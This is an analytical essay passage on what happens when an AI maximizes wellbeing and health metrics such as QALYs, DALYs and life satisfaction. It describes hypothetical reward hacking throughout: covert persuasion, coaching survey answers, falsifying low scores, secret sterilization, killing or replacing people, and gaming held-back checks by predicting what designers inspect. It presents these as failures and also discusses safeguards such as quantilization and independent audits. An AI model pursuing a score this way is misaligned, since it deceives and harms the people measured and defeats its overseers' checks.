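So far, the best evidence about AI persuasion comes from politics and charity. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), AI systems and people argued for policies in text conversations that lasted a median of 14 minutes. The AI shifted opinions by 4.6 percentage points more than elite debaters, even though the debaters had chosen the topics and prepared for hours. In another experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a neutral chat, a conversation with the AI raised the average gift by about 21p, and one with a professional canvasser raised it by about 7p.

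The AI seems to have won mainly by making more factual claims per conversation. When it had to write at human length and speed, it only tied with debaters who had practised against it. The accuracy of the claims made little difference, which is worrying when a system gains from any change of mind. But when the researchers contacted participants again five to ten months later, the shift in opinion had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9.

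Persuasion was much weaker in ordinary use. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) gave 3,160 people a chatbot to use as they liked. For some, the chatbot covertly argued against their view of universal basic income whenever the subject arose naturally. Eight weeks of this moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, barely distinguishable from zero, while a single openly persuasive conversation moved it by 0.36. Even after the researchers added features to encourage conversations about the economy, 40% of the covert group never encountered the subject.

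An AI that maximized life satisfaction would probably have more chances to persuade people, because they talk to chatbots about their own lives far more readily than about basic income. If it could talk to them just before each survey, it also wouldn't matter much that persuasion fades. But people may be harder to persuade about their own lives, because they know more about them than about an unfamiliar policy. Nobody has tested this, and we can't infer the answer from the results on political persuasion.

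Such an AI would have reason to pursue even the covert effect, which is too small for any of the people affected to notice. If life satisfaction has a standard deviation of 2 points, the effect of 0.034 standard deviations is about 0.07 points. Across 50 million people for a year, that comes to 3.4 million WELLBYs, worth £44 billion at HM Treasury's valuation.

### The experience machine

The most extreme way to change people is to cut the connection between their experiences and the world. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the philosopher Robert Nozick imagined a machine that could give people any experiences they wanted. Someone inside might feel that she was writing a great novel or making a friend, and wouldn't know that she was floating in a tank with electrodes attached to her brain. Nozick thought most of us would refuse to plug in for life, because we want to do things and not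 only experience doing them. If that is right, wellbeing can't consist only of how life feels.

An AI that maximized life satisfaction would have a strong reason to build a machine that gives people convincing simulated experiences. An AI that maximized QALYs might too, because a woman in the machine who believed she was walking along a beach would tick "no problems" for mobility on a health questionnaire.

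Critics doubt that people refuse to plug into Nozick's experience machine because they value contact with reality. People may fear that the machine would break down or worry about abandoning their families, although the thought experiment asks them to set such worries aside. They may also prefer the life they already have. The philosopher Felipe De Brigard (2010) tested this last explanation by telling people that they were already in a machine and asking whether they wanted to leave. About half of those told nothing about their real life chose to stay, as did most of those told that they were really in prison. If contact with reality mattered as much as Nozick supposed, more people should have wanted to leave.

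These results weaken the argument against hedonism, but they do little to defend life satisfaction as a goal, because it is supposed to reflect people's own standards. A woman in the machine who wants children may give her life a 9 because she falsely believes she has two. By her own standards, her life is going much worse than she thinks. Even a hedonist could object to an AI that plugged people in without asking, because many would refuse if asked.

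### Indices that combine several measures

An AI that maximized the Human Development Index would have no reason to drug people to make them happy, or to avoid making them miserable, because the index doesn't include how they feel. The index counts years of schooling rather than what students learn, so the AI could raise the score by keeping students in school until they were 25, even if they learned little. The health and income scores also have upper limits, and the AI would gain nothing by improving health or income beyond them.

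Adding survey questions would make the index sensitive to misery but would also bring back the incentive to coach people's answers. The AI would work on whichever component raised the index most for a given effort. Mixing objective and subjective measures still helps somewhat, because an AI that coached everyone to report perfect satisfaction would also have to keep them alive to raise life expectancy.

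If people choose the weights, as they do in the Better Life Index, the AI could also raise the score by influencing their choices. Suppose a country scores 9 for housing and 4 for work-life balance, and people weight the two equally, for an average of 6.5. If the AI persuades them to give housing 80% of the weight, the average rises to 8 without any change in housing or work-life balance.

### Changing who exists

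A powerful AI could change the size of the population, which would affect most of these measures in ways their designers didn't intend. Every new life whose years have a positive average weight adds to total QALYs. A child who lives 80 years at an average weight of 0.85 adds 68 QALYs, about 26 times Ruth's gain from her heart drug. Even with discounting at 3.5% a year, the child adds about 24, more than ten times Ruth's discounted gain. An AI that maximized total QALYs would therefore put much of its effort into increasing births and would count contraception as a loss.

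This is the health version of the total view in population ethics. On that view, the best population is the one with the greatest total wellbeing. Parfit showed that it leads to what he called the Repugnant Conclusion: a large enough population of people whose lives are barely worth living is better than a smaller one whose members all live very well. For example, 1,000 people who each live 80 years at a weight of 0.9 have 72,000 QALYs in total, while 10,000 people who each live 80 years at 0.1 have 80,000.

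Maximizing a total can also favour replacing people. Ruth has 3 QALYs left without her drug. If housing were so scarce that a couple could have a child only after she died, killing her would raise the total by 65. In *The world destruction argument*, Knutsson (2019) argues more generally that ordinary utilitarianism implies it would be right to kill everyone and replace them with happier beings. Knutsson is replying to philosophers who reject the view that we should only minimize suffering because it implies that painlessly killing everyone would be right. Utilitarians usually answer that killing is unlikely to be the best option in real life. That answer is reasonable for people, who can rarely predict the results and depend on others' trust, but it is less comforting for an AI with enough power and foresight to make replacement work.

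DALYs have the opposite problem, because the total is lowest, at zero, when there are no people. *Ethical Challenges in Using DALYs to Inform Health Interventions* (Campbell, 2025) gives the example of a fertility treatment that averts 5 DALYs for a couple. Their child will probably die at 80, which adds 6.6 DALYs if the ideal lifespan is 86.6 years. The treatment therefore adds 1.6 DALYs overall and counts as harmful, although it was good for the couple and bad for nobody. The child's death would count for even more DALYs under a real reference table, because people who reach 80 can expect to live past 86.6.

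An AI told to minimize DALYs could do so without killing anyone, by secretly sterilizing everyone. Thirty years of infertility count as only 0.24 DALYs, while preventing one birth averts at least 6.6, so by this measure mass sterilization would be among the most effective health programmes ever devised.

Over a long enough period, even killing everyone would lower the total number of DALYs. If the world's 8 billion people each lost an average of 55 years, their deaths would add 440 billion DALYs. If people went on living as they do now, they would reach that number in about 157 years, at the 2023 rate of 2.8 billion a year. Murray's 3% discount rate, since abandoned, would reverse the result, because 2.8 billion DALYs a year forever would then count as only about 93 billion today, less than half the discounted total from killing everyone. But a birth would not reduce the total at any discount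 rate.

Some researchers now compare threats to humanity in DALYs. According to the World Health Summit's *Launch of the Findings from the Lancet Commission*, the commission compares dangers such as pandemics, wars and misused AI by the DALYs that policy could avert between 2025 and 2100. It puts threats that could cause human extinction in a separate tier. That separation is sensible, and 75 years is also too short for extinction to look like an improvement by the figures above. Campbell suggests that such work should count the years of healthy life that exist because of a policy. This makes extinction very bad, but it is the total view again, which rewards every extra birth.

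Maximizing an average doesn't reward an AI simply for increasing the population, but it can reward getting rid of people. If three people rate their lives 8, 8 and 2, the average is 6, and without the third person it is 8. The AI could remove him from the figures by killing him, getting him to emigrate or moving him to a prison that the survey doesn't cover. Adding a happy person can also lower an average. Parfit imagined Adam and Eve living wonderful lives, then being joined by a vast number of others whose lives are almost as good. The average falls, but it is absurd to say that the larger population is worse. Adding a bad life can also raise an average. If a life is worth living only above a score of 2, and two people score 1, adding a third who scores 1.5 raises the average from 1 to about 1.17.

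### Counting only people who are alive now

Health economists mostly avoid these problems by not counting new lives. Keller and Chambers (2022), in *Valuing infertility treatment*, argue that QALYs are for valuing improvements in patients' health, and that conceiving a person can't improve that person's health. If a baby's QALYs counted as a benefit of fertility treatment, every pregnancy prevented by a family planning clinic would have to count as a loss.

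In practice, researchers are less consistent. *Evaluating Cost-effectiveness of Interventions That Affect Fertility and Childbearing* reviewed 108 studies and found that researchers often chose outcomes that made the treatment look good. Stover, Rosen and colleagues (2017) were fairly careful in *The case for investing in the male condom*. Their main estimates of the benefits of preventing pregnancies counted only mothers' DALYs. *Scaling Up Family Planning to Reduce Maternal and Child Mortality*, a model of South Africa in which births fall by about 23%, credits contraception with 354,000 life years gained for children. Many of those children probably avoided an early death only because they were never conceived. An AI that maximized such a figure could prevent all births, because every child death avoided that way would count as life years gained.

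Designers could therefore tell an AI to count only people alive on the day it starts. The AI would gain nothing from extra births, from sterilizing people or from replacing Ruth with a baby. It could still gain from the deaths of people with negative weights, since they are among the people counted. Designers using an average would also need to keep people in the calculation after they die. If the third man's score dropped from 2 to 0 when he died and still counted, the average would fall from 6 to about 5.3 instead of rising to 8.

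The restriction also leaves out everyone who will be born later. Such an AI would have no reason to prevent waste from leaking in 200 years, or to prevent humanity from ending with a generation that died childless and content. It would even neglect children born next year. Suppose a £10 course of vitamins before conception would prevent a disability that costs £100,000 to treat. The AI wouldn't buy the vitamins, because the child doesn't exist yet. If its designers updated the list of people every year, it would pay for the treatment after the birth.

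One compromise, which Keller and Chambers take from recent guidelines, is to count future people only if they would exist whichever option is chosen. The baby's health then counts as a benefit of screening during pregnancy, but the baby's existence doesn't count as a benefit of fertility treatment. The rule suits a clinic but works badly for choices that affect who is conceived. The Zika epidemic caused severe brain damage in many babies, and Campbell cites an estimate of about 30 DALYs for each affected child in Brazil. Health workers gave women contraception so they could delay pregnancy. But a child conceived months later comes from a different egg and sperm, so the delay didn't make any particular child healthier, a difficulty Parfit called the non-identity problem.

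Nearly every choice a powerful AI made would affect who is born, because large policies change whom people meet and when they have children. Parfit thought that a century or two after a choice between two such policies, there might be no one alive who would have existed under either one. A rule that counts only people who would exist whichever policy was chosen would then count almost no one in the distant future.

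None of these restrictions brings in animals, which can't answer questionnaires. An AI that maximized human QALYs would favor crueller farming if it made eggs slightly cheaper and so improved poor families' diets. Adding animals to the total would require scores that experts can't agree on. Knutsson reports two experts' ratings of the lives of American farm animals on a scale from −10 to 10. Both rated the lives of caged hens very low, at −8 and −7, but for chickens raised for meat, one gave a score of 3 and the other −8. Depending on which score it used, an AI would have a reason either to breed billions more of these chickens or to stop breeding them at all.

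### Wouldn't a capable AI understand what its designers meant?

One objection is that no intelligent system would interpret the goal so literally, since anyone who asks an AI to minimize the burden of disease obviously doesn't want humanity to die out. Today's language models could explain why, and if a health minister typed that request into a chatbot, it would probably suggest vaccines and clean water.

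This is a good reply when the measure is part of an instruction. Developers have trained chatbots to do what people mean, so a chatbot asked to maximize QALYs will usually treat the phrase as shorthand for improving people's health. Its objective is then closer to carrying out the minister's intentions than to maximizing QALYs, which are a clue to what those intentions are.

The reply is much weaker when the measure is the reward in training. Suppose two versions of a system both understand that QALYs stand for good lives. One raises them only in ways its designers would approve of, while the other also gives patients the EQ-5D questionnaire on their good days. The second gets the higher score, so training favours it, even though both understand the designers equally well. Better understanding may make the problem worse, because a system that knows what its designers would object to can also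 predict what they will check.

People, too, can understand a purpose without sharing it. Most adults know that sexual desire evolved because it led to children, and many use contraception anyway. Managers at the Bristol eye clinics presumably knew that the target for new patients existed to protect people's sight, but cancelled follow-up appointments to meet it.

An AI trained to maximize a measure wouldn't necessarily adopt that measure as its goal. It might learn habits that scored well in training, some of them harmless, and never look for stranger ways to improve its score. So it is far from certain that a system trained on DALYs would try to prevent births. But if it didn't, the reason would be that training had given it another goal or that its options were limited, not that DALYs were a safe measure to choose.

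## Can the measures be made safer to optimize?

Health economists have spent decades revising the QALY, mostly to make it fairer. AI researchers have worked more on stopping systems from pursuing any score too hard. These efforts address different failures, so a fairer QALY could still reward an AI for restricting contraception to increase births, and a cautious AI could still allocate the last intensive-care bed unfairly.

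### Extra weight for severe illness

NICE's severity modifier, the rule that multiplies QALYs by 1.2 or 1.7 for severe illnesses, judges severity by the health that patients stand to lose under current care. Wailoo (2024), in *A Guide to Calculating Severity Shortfall for NICE Evaluations*, explains the two ways of measuring it. The absolute shortfall is the number of QALYs that people of the same age and sex can expect, minus the number that patients can expect. The proportional shortfall is that loss as a share of what people without the condition can expect. NICE uses whichever gives the higher weight:

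| Weight on QALYs gained | Proportional shortfall | Absolute shortfall |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Below 0.85 | Below 12 |
| 1.2 | 0.85 to 0.95 | 12 to 18 |
| 1.7 | 0.95 or more | 18 or more |

Suppose a typical 70-year-old can expect 9 QALYs after discounting. Ruth can expect 2.8 without the new drug, so her absolute shortfall is 6.2 QALYs and her proportional shortfall is 0.69. At those levels, her drug gets no extra weight. If she could expect only 1 QALY without the drug, her proportional shortfall would be 0.89 and each QALY gained would count as 1.2.

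The modifier addresses the complaint that a plain total doesn't account for how badly off people are, but it multiplies the existing quality weights without correcting them. For young boys with Duchenne, a drug that only delays death yields 0.88 QALYs, or 1.5 with a weight of 1.7. That is still far below the 4.15 they would get under the evLY, which values all added years equally. Multiplying also makes negative weights more dangerous. If a patient's remaining years count as −1 QALY, an AI that applied the rule mechanically would score her early death as a gain of 1.7 instead of 1.

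The rule also creates an incentive to let current care get worse, because a disease counts as more severe when current care is poor. Suppose people of a certain age can expect 10 QALYs, patients with a disease can expect 0.6, and a new treatment raises that to 3.6. The proportional shortfall is 0.94, which carries a weight of 1.2, so the gain of 3 QALYs counts as 3.6. If current care got worse and patients could expect only 0.5 QALYs, the shortfall would reach 0.95, and the gain would count as 3.1 × 1.7, or about 5.3. A drug company can't easily make the health service worse, but an AI that both ran the hospitals and chose the treatments could. A sliding scale would remove the jump at 0.95, but worse care would still raise the weight.

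As Wailoo, Bell Gorrod and colleagues explain in *The NICE experience of designing and utilising severity weights*, NICE chose the weights of 1.2 and 1.7 and their cut-offs to match the average weight under an older rule, which favoured life-extending drugs for people with less than two years to live. This kept the cost to the health service roughly the same. NICE didn't base the weights on a study of how much people care about severity. The cut-offs also affect age groups differently. From about age 62, people can expect fewer than 12 discounted QALYs even without the condition, so older patients can normally qualify only through the proportional shortfall.

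The public may want more weight on severity than NICE gives. *Understanding Societal Preferences for Priority by Disease Severity in England and Wales* (2026) surveyed 990 people and found that concern begins at much smaller shortfalls than those at which NICE starts adding weight. Concern stops rising at a proportional shortfall of about 0.65, where NICE still gives no extra weight. According to Pharmacy Business' *People willing to pay more for medicines to treat severe conditions*, the drug industry's trade body commissioned and paid for the research. The trade body's members would gain from higher weights.

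### An equity weight that reverses a choice

The severity modifier depends only on future health, so someone ill since childhood gets no more weight than someone who fell ill last week if their prospects are the same. Distributional cost-effectiveness analysis estimates which social groups gain health from a decision and which lose it because the money is no longer available for other care. Analysts can then give extra weight to groups that have less health over their whole lives.

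*Fairer decisions, better health for all* (Cookson, Mirelman and colleagues, 2016) compares two ways of reminding people in England to attend bowel cancer screening. The health service could send everyone a general reminder, or send a personal reminder from the family doctor to groups that seldom attended. At birth, people in the most deprived fifth of neighbourhoods could expect 61.7 QALYs, compared with 73.5 in the least deprived fifth. The general reminder produced more health in total but widened this gap, while the personal reminder narrowed it.

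To compare the two, analysts need a number, ε, for how much inequality matters. A QALY for a group with lifetime health h gets a weight proportional to h^(−ε). At ε = 0, everyone's QALYs count equally. At ε = 8, a QALY for the most deprived fifth counts for (73.5/61.7)⁸, or about 4.1 times as much as one for the least deprived. Suppose the general reminder gives 50 QALYs to the most deprived fifth and 200 to the least deprived, while the personal reminder gives them 90 and 40. (These figures are invented to match the study's turning point, and leave out the groups in between.)

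| ε | Weight on the most deprived | General reminder | Personal reminder |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 250 | 130 |
| 5 | 2.4 | 320 | 256 |
| 8 | 4.1 | 403 | 405 |
| 11 | 6.9 | 543 | 657 |

In the real study too, the personal reminder was the better choice when ε was above about 8. In survey data, the English public's average ε was around 11, so on that evidence most people would accept less total health for a fairer distribution.

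The equity weights also depend on how researchers measure health. *The Apparent Discrepancy Between Social Inequality in Disability-Free and Quality-Adjusted Life Expectancy* (2026) compared QALYs with measures that record only whether a person is free of disability or in good health. At ε = 10, the yes-or-no measures produced weights four times as high as QALYs did. They count a year with a disability as no better than being dead, which exaggerates how badly off deprived neighbourhoods are. Disabled people could reasonably object to a fairness correction based on that assumption.

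Very high values of ε cause a different problem. In Cookson and colleagues' paper on the wellbeing QALY, an infinite ε means that only the worst-off person or group counts. An AI following this rule would spend a hospital's whole budget to slightly ease one patient's incurable pain.

NICE's *Support document* tells analysts not to apply fixed equity weights to QALYs, and NICE's *Health inequalities modular update consultation* (2025) explains why: inequalities have different causes and affect different groups, and studies of how much the public cares about them disagree widely. Committees may instead accept a higher cost per QALY for a treatment that substantially reduces inequality, and demand a lower one for a treatment that increases it, but only in exceptional cases. They seldom have much evidence about a treatment's effect on inequality, because the analysis needs a lot of data. NICE's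 *Monitoring and implementation of the health inequalities modular update* (2026) found only two appraisals in the previous 14 months in which companies had submitted such an analysis.

A committee can reasonably leave the equity weight to judgement, but an AI that maximizes a total can't, because a designer who supplies no weight has in effect chosen a weight of 1.

### Protecting the lowest score

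Equity weights don't stop an AI from sacrificing one part of everyone's life for the rest. Suppose an index scores health, comfort and friendship from 0 to 10. A life that scores 9, 9 and 1 has an ordinary average of 6.3, and a life that scores 6, 6 and 6 has an average of 6, so an AI maximizing the average would choose the nearly friendless life. An AI maximizing the geometric mean, which the HDI uses, would choose the even life, because its geometric mean is 6 and the lopsided life's is 4.3.

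The geometric mean also rises most when the lowest dimension improves. In the lopsided life, raising friendship from 1 to 2 adds 1.1 to the score, while raising health from 9 to 10 adds 0.15. But gains in one dimension can offset losses in another. In the even life, friendship could fall from 6 to 3 without lowering the score if health and comfort both rose to about 8.5.

A minimum level is stricter. If friendship may not fall below 4, no improvement in health can make up for a score of 3. Ruan and colleagues include such minimums in their approval rule. Minimums don't protect scores above them, though, so an AI maximizing an ordinary average could lower friendship from 7 to 4 for a slightly larger gain in comfort. Combining a minimum with a geometric mean would make that trade less attractive.

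Minimum levels are hard to write into a reward function. If a breach carries a fixed penalty, a large enough gain elsewhere will outweigh it. If the penalty is infinite, the AI can hardly do anything, because almost every action has some small risk of causing a breach. Designers therefore have to choose an acceptable risk, such as 1%, and an AI that benefits from taking risks will go right up to that limit.

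Neither method protects anything outside the index. In the earlier example of four goods, the index counted health and comfort but left out friendship and independence. Replacing the sum with a geometric mean still leaves health and comfort at 7.1 and the other two at zero. If the designers added friendship to the index, the AI would bring health, comfort and friendship to about 5.8 each and still reduce independence to zero.

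The geometric mean can be a worse target than an ordinary average when data is corrupted. Falsely recording the friendship score as 6 instead of 1 adds 3.5 to the geometric mean but only 1.7 to the ordinary average. A system optimizing the geometric mean therefore gains the most by falsifying the dimension in which people are doing worst.

### Searching less hard

Designers can also leave the measure alone and limit how hard the AI pursues it. The economist Herbert Simon called accepting any option that is good enough "satisficing." An AI might look for a discharge plan worth at least 0.5 QALYs more than the average plan, and stop when it finds one. This saves effort and usually avoids the strangest plans, because ordinary ones turn up sooner. However, the AI would accept an extreme plan that reaches the target as readily as a sensible one. An AI that has to be nearly certain of reaching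 the target may also keep going long after a person would stop. It could build spare hospitals or take control of the patient survey to remove the last small chance of failure.

Quantilization, which the AI researcher Jessica Taylor proposed in 2016, starts from a range of ordinary actions, such as the discharge plans that experienced doctors write. The AI ranks these by score and picks one at random from a top fraction, such as the best 10%. At 10%, no plan becomes more than ten times as likely as it was among the doctors. The expected harm is therefore at most ten times what the doctors' plans would cause, even if the measure is badly wrong. If one in 100,000 of the doctors' plans is disastrous, at most one in 10,000 of the AI's will be.

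The right fraction depends on how common errors are. In the earlier example, a typing mistake adds 10 QALYs to the score of one plan in 1,000, and true values have a standard deviation of 1 QALY:

| AI picks at random from | Share of picks with a mistake | Average true gain |
|---|---|---|
| Top 10% | 1% | 1.7 |
| Top 1% | 10% | 2.4 |
| Top 0.1% | Almost 100% | About 0 |

Designers who don't know how often such mistakes occur can't tell whether 1% is the best choice or whether 0.1% is safe. The guarantee also weakens when an AI takes many steps. If it picks from the top tenth at each of three steps, a harmful sequence can become 1,000 times as likely. The AI inherits the doctors' faults, such as a habit of undertreating disabled patients, and it will never find a cure that no doctor would have tried.

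Another approach is to subtract a penalty for departing from normal behaviour:

score = measure − λ × distance from normal,

where λ sets how much departures cost. Developers already train chatbots this way, with KL divergence from the original model as the distance. The penalty works less well when errors are heavy-tailed, because, as Kwa and colleagues proved, a chatbot can then reach a very high score with little measured departure and be no more useful than before.

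The penalty also depends on what "normal" means. If it means what would have happened without the AI, curing heart failure counts as a large departure, and the penalty discourages it. Undoing a good result can also reduce the penalty. An AI rewarded for each successful operation could have a reason to let the patient die afterwards, since that would bring the world closer to how it would have been without the AI.

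Designers who don't trust any one measure can make the AI uncertain about which is right. Suppose an AI gives QALYs and WELLBYs equal probability and, like HM Treasury, treats seven WELLBYs as worth one QALY. It can provide either hip operations, which produce 8 QALYs and 56 WELLBYs, or a drug that makes healthy people content, which produces no QALYs but 140 WELLBYs, equivalent to 20 QALYs. The AI chooses the drug because its average value is 10 QALYs, compared with 8 for the operations. The average is still a fixed objective, and the measure that is easiest to inflate dominates it.

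A more cautious AI would judge each option by its lowest score. It would then score the drug at 0 and choose the operations. But it would also reject the befriending scheme for any pensioners who are lonely but healthy, because the benefit shows up only in WELLBYs. Caution also may not help if the right measure isn't among those the AI considers. Neither QALYs nor WELLBYs measure privacy directly, so an AI could put cameras in people's homes as long as most people got used to them.

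Uncertainty can also give an AI a reason to consult people before acting, because their reactions are evidence about which measure is right. That reason weakens as the AI becomes more confident, even if its confidence is unjustified.

### Measures the AI doesn't train on

A held-back measure is one kept out of an AI's training so that it can be used to check the results. A hospital whose AI maximized QALYs might check how many discharged patients return as emergencies, and how many are living where they wanted to live. Such checks work only if they don't share the training measure's flaws. A life satisfaction survey would be a poor check on a chatbot trained for users' approval, because flattery could raise both satisfaction and approval.

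A held-back measure also loses its independence once developers use it to choose between models. Suppose a company trains 100 versions of a system and releases the one with the best held-back score. If true values and errors vary as much as they did for the discharge plans, the released version will on average score about 1.25 points above the mean, but its true value will be only about 0.45 points above the mean.

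If the errors are random, a second survey with new patients will give about 0.45, the right figure, but if the winner scored well because it flatters people, the second survey will be wrong in the same way. The same problem can develop more slowly when a company tests one model, dislikes the result, adjusts the training and tests again. An outside body could reduce the problem by keeping one measure secret, limiting how often a company may test a model, and reporting only whether the model passed. The company would then learn less about what to fix.

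Randomized trials can show whether an AI helps at all if one group goes without it. Most chatbot trials so far have not included such a group. If people's life satisfaction averaged 6.0 without a chatbot, 5.8 with one model and 5.5 with another, a trial of the two models alone would make the less harmful one look like an improvement. Even a good trial can miss effects on a whole society, because people in the group without AI still have friends, employers and doctors who use it.

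Some harms also take years to appear. Ruan and colleagues note that a person's loneliness score can stay the same while she loses people she could call when ill. Following people for longer and asking about such changes would help, though it costs more and delays the results.

An independent body could also survey people at times the AI can't predict and keep their answers confidential. This would stop the AI from coaching patients just before a survey or altering the records, but not from gradually lowering Maya's hopes.

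Checks like these find harm after it has happened, which is too late for the worst cases. Designers can therefore treat some rights as constraints, and forbid an AI to kill, sterilize, drug or deceive people whatever the gain. *Fairer decisions, better health for all* explains how to calculate the health lost to an ethical constraint, by comparing the best option that respects it with the best option overall. In the hospital that could treat 100 people like Maya and Tom, dividing the operations equally produced 200 fewer QALYs than the best option. A society can decide to accept that loss. But rights need interpretation, and an AI optimizing a score may look for cases the wording doesn't cover. For example, a ban on deception might not cover dwelling on how tiring Maya's commute was.

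### Revising the measure with the people it affects

Somebody still has to choose ε, the minimum levels and the dimensions of the index. Designers could involve the people affected, including disabled people, and revise these choices as problems appear. People who live with a condition often notice what a short description leaves out, which is a good practical reason to involve them. For example, the disability weight for hearing loss rose more than sixfold after a new description included its effect on relationships, and deaf people could have told researchers about that effect earlier.

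Consultation is less good at producing agreement. In 2025 NICE recruited 30 members of the public for ten hours of workshops on severity. Many changed their views when they learned that paying for new drugs means giving up other care. They found the cut-offs and weights arbitrary, and some worried that drug companies would set prices to exploit them. But participants did not agree on whether to change the cut-offs and weights. Most also opposed extra weight for disadvantaged groups, although a few younger participants from minority ethnic backgrounds considered it essential.

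That majority view is hard to reconcile with an ε of 11, which makes one QALY for the most deprived fifth worth almost seven for the least deprived fifth. A group of thirty may be unrepresentative, or people may answer differently when they have time to discuss what others would lose under a given weight. Either way, a designer who consulted the English public could get opposite instructions depending on the method.

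NICE's *Questions from the public* (2026) says that a larger study of severity weights should report by the end of 2027. *Theme 2*, a description of the project by the research unit EEPRU, says that researchers will consult patient and public representatives on the study's design but will collect preferences from the general public. Disabled people can therefore influence how researchers ask the questions, but they will be a minority of those whose answers set the weights.

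Consultation therefore leaves the dispute about values unsettled, because someone has to decide whom to invite, what to ask them and what to do when they disagree. Suppose 90 patients vote to give operations to whoever gains the most QALYs, and 10 disabled patients vote against. Under majority rule, the disabled patients lose their equal claim to be saved. Giving them a veto over every decision would let them overrule the other 90 each time. A better arrangement might give disabled people a veto over rules that lower their chance of being saved, and let everyone vote on how to spend the rest of the budget. Choosing this arrangement is also a value judgement, but patients can see who made it and argue for changing it. An AI scored on the revised measure would have an incentive to influence their votes, so patients would need information and advice from sources it didn't control.
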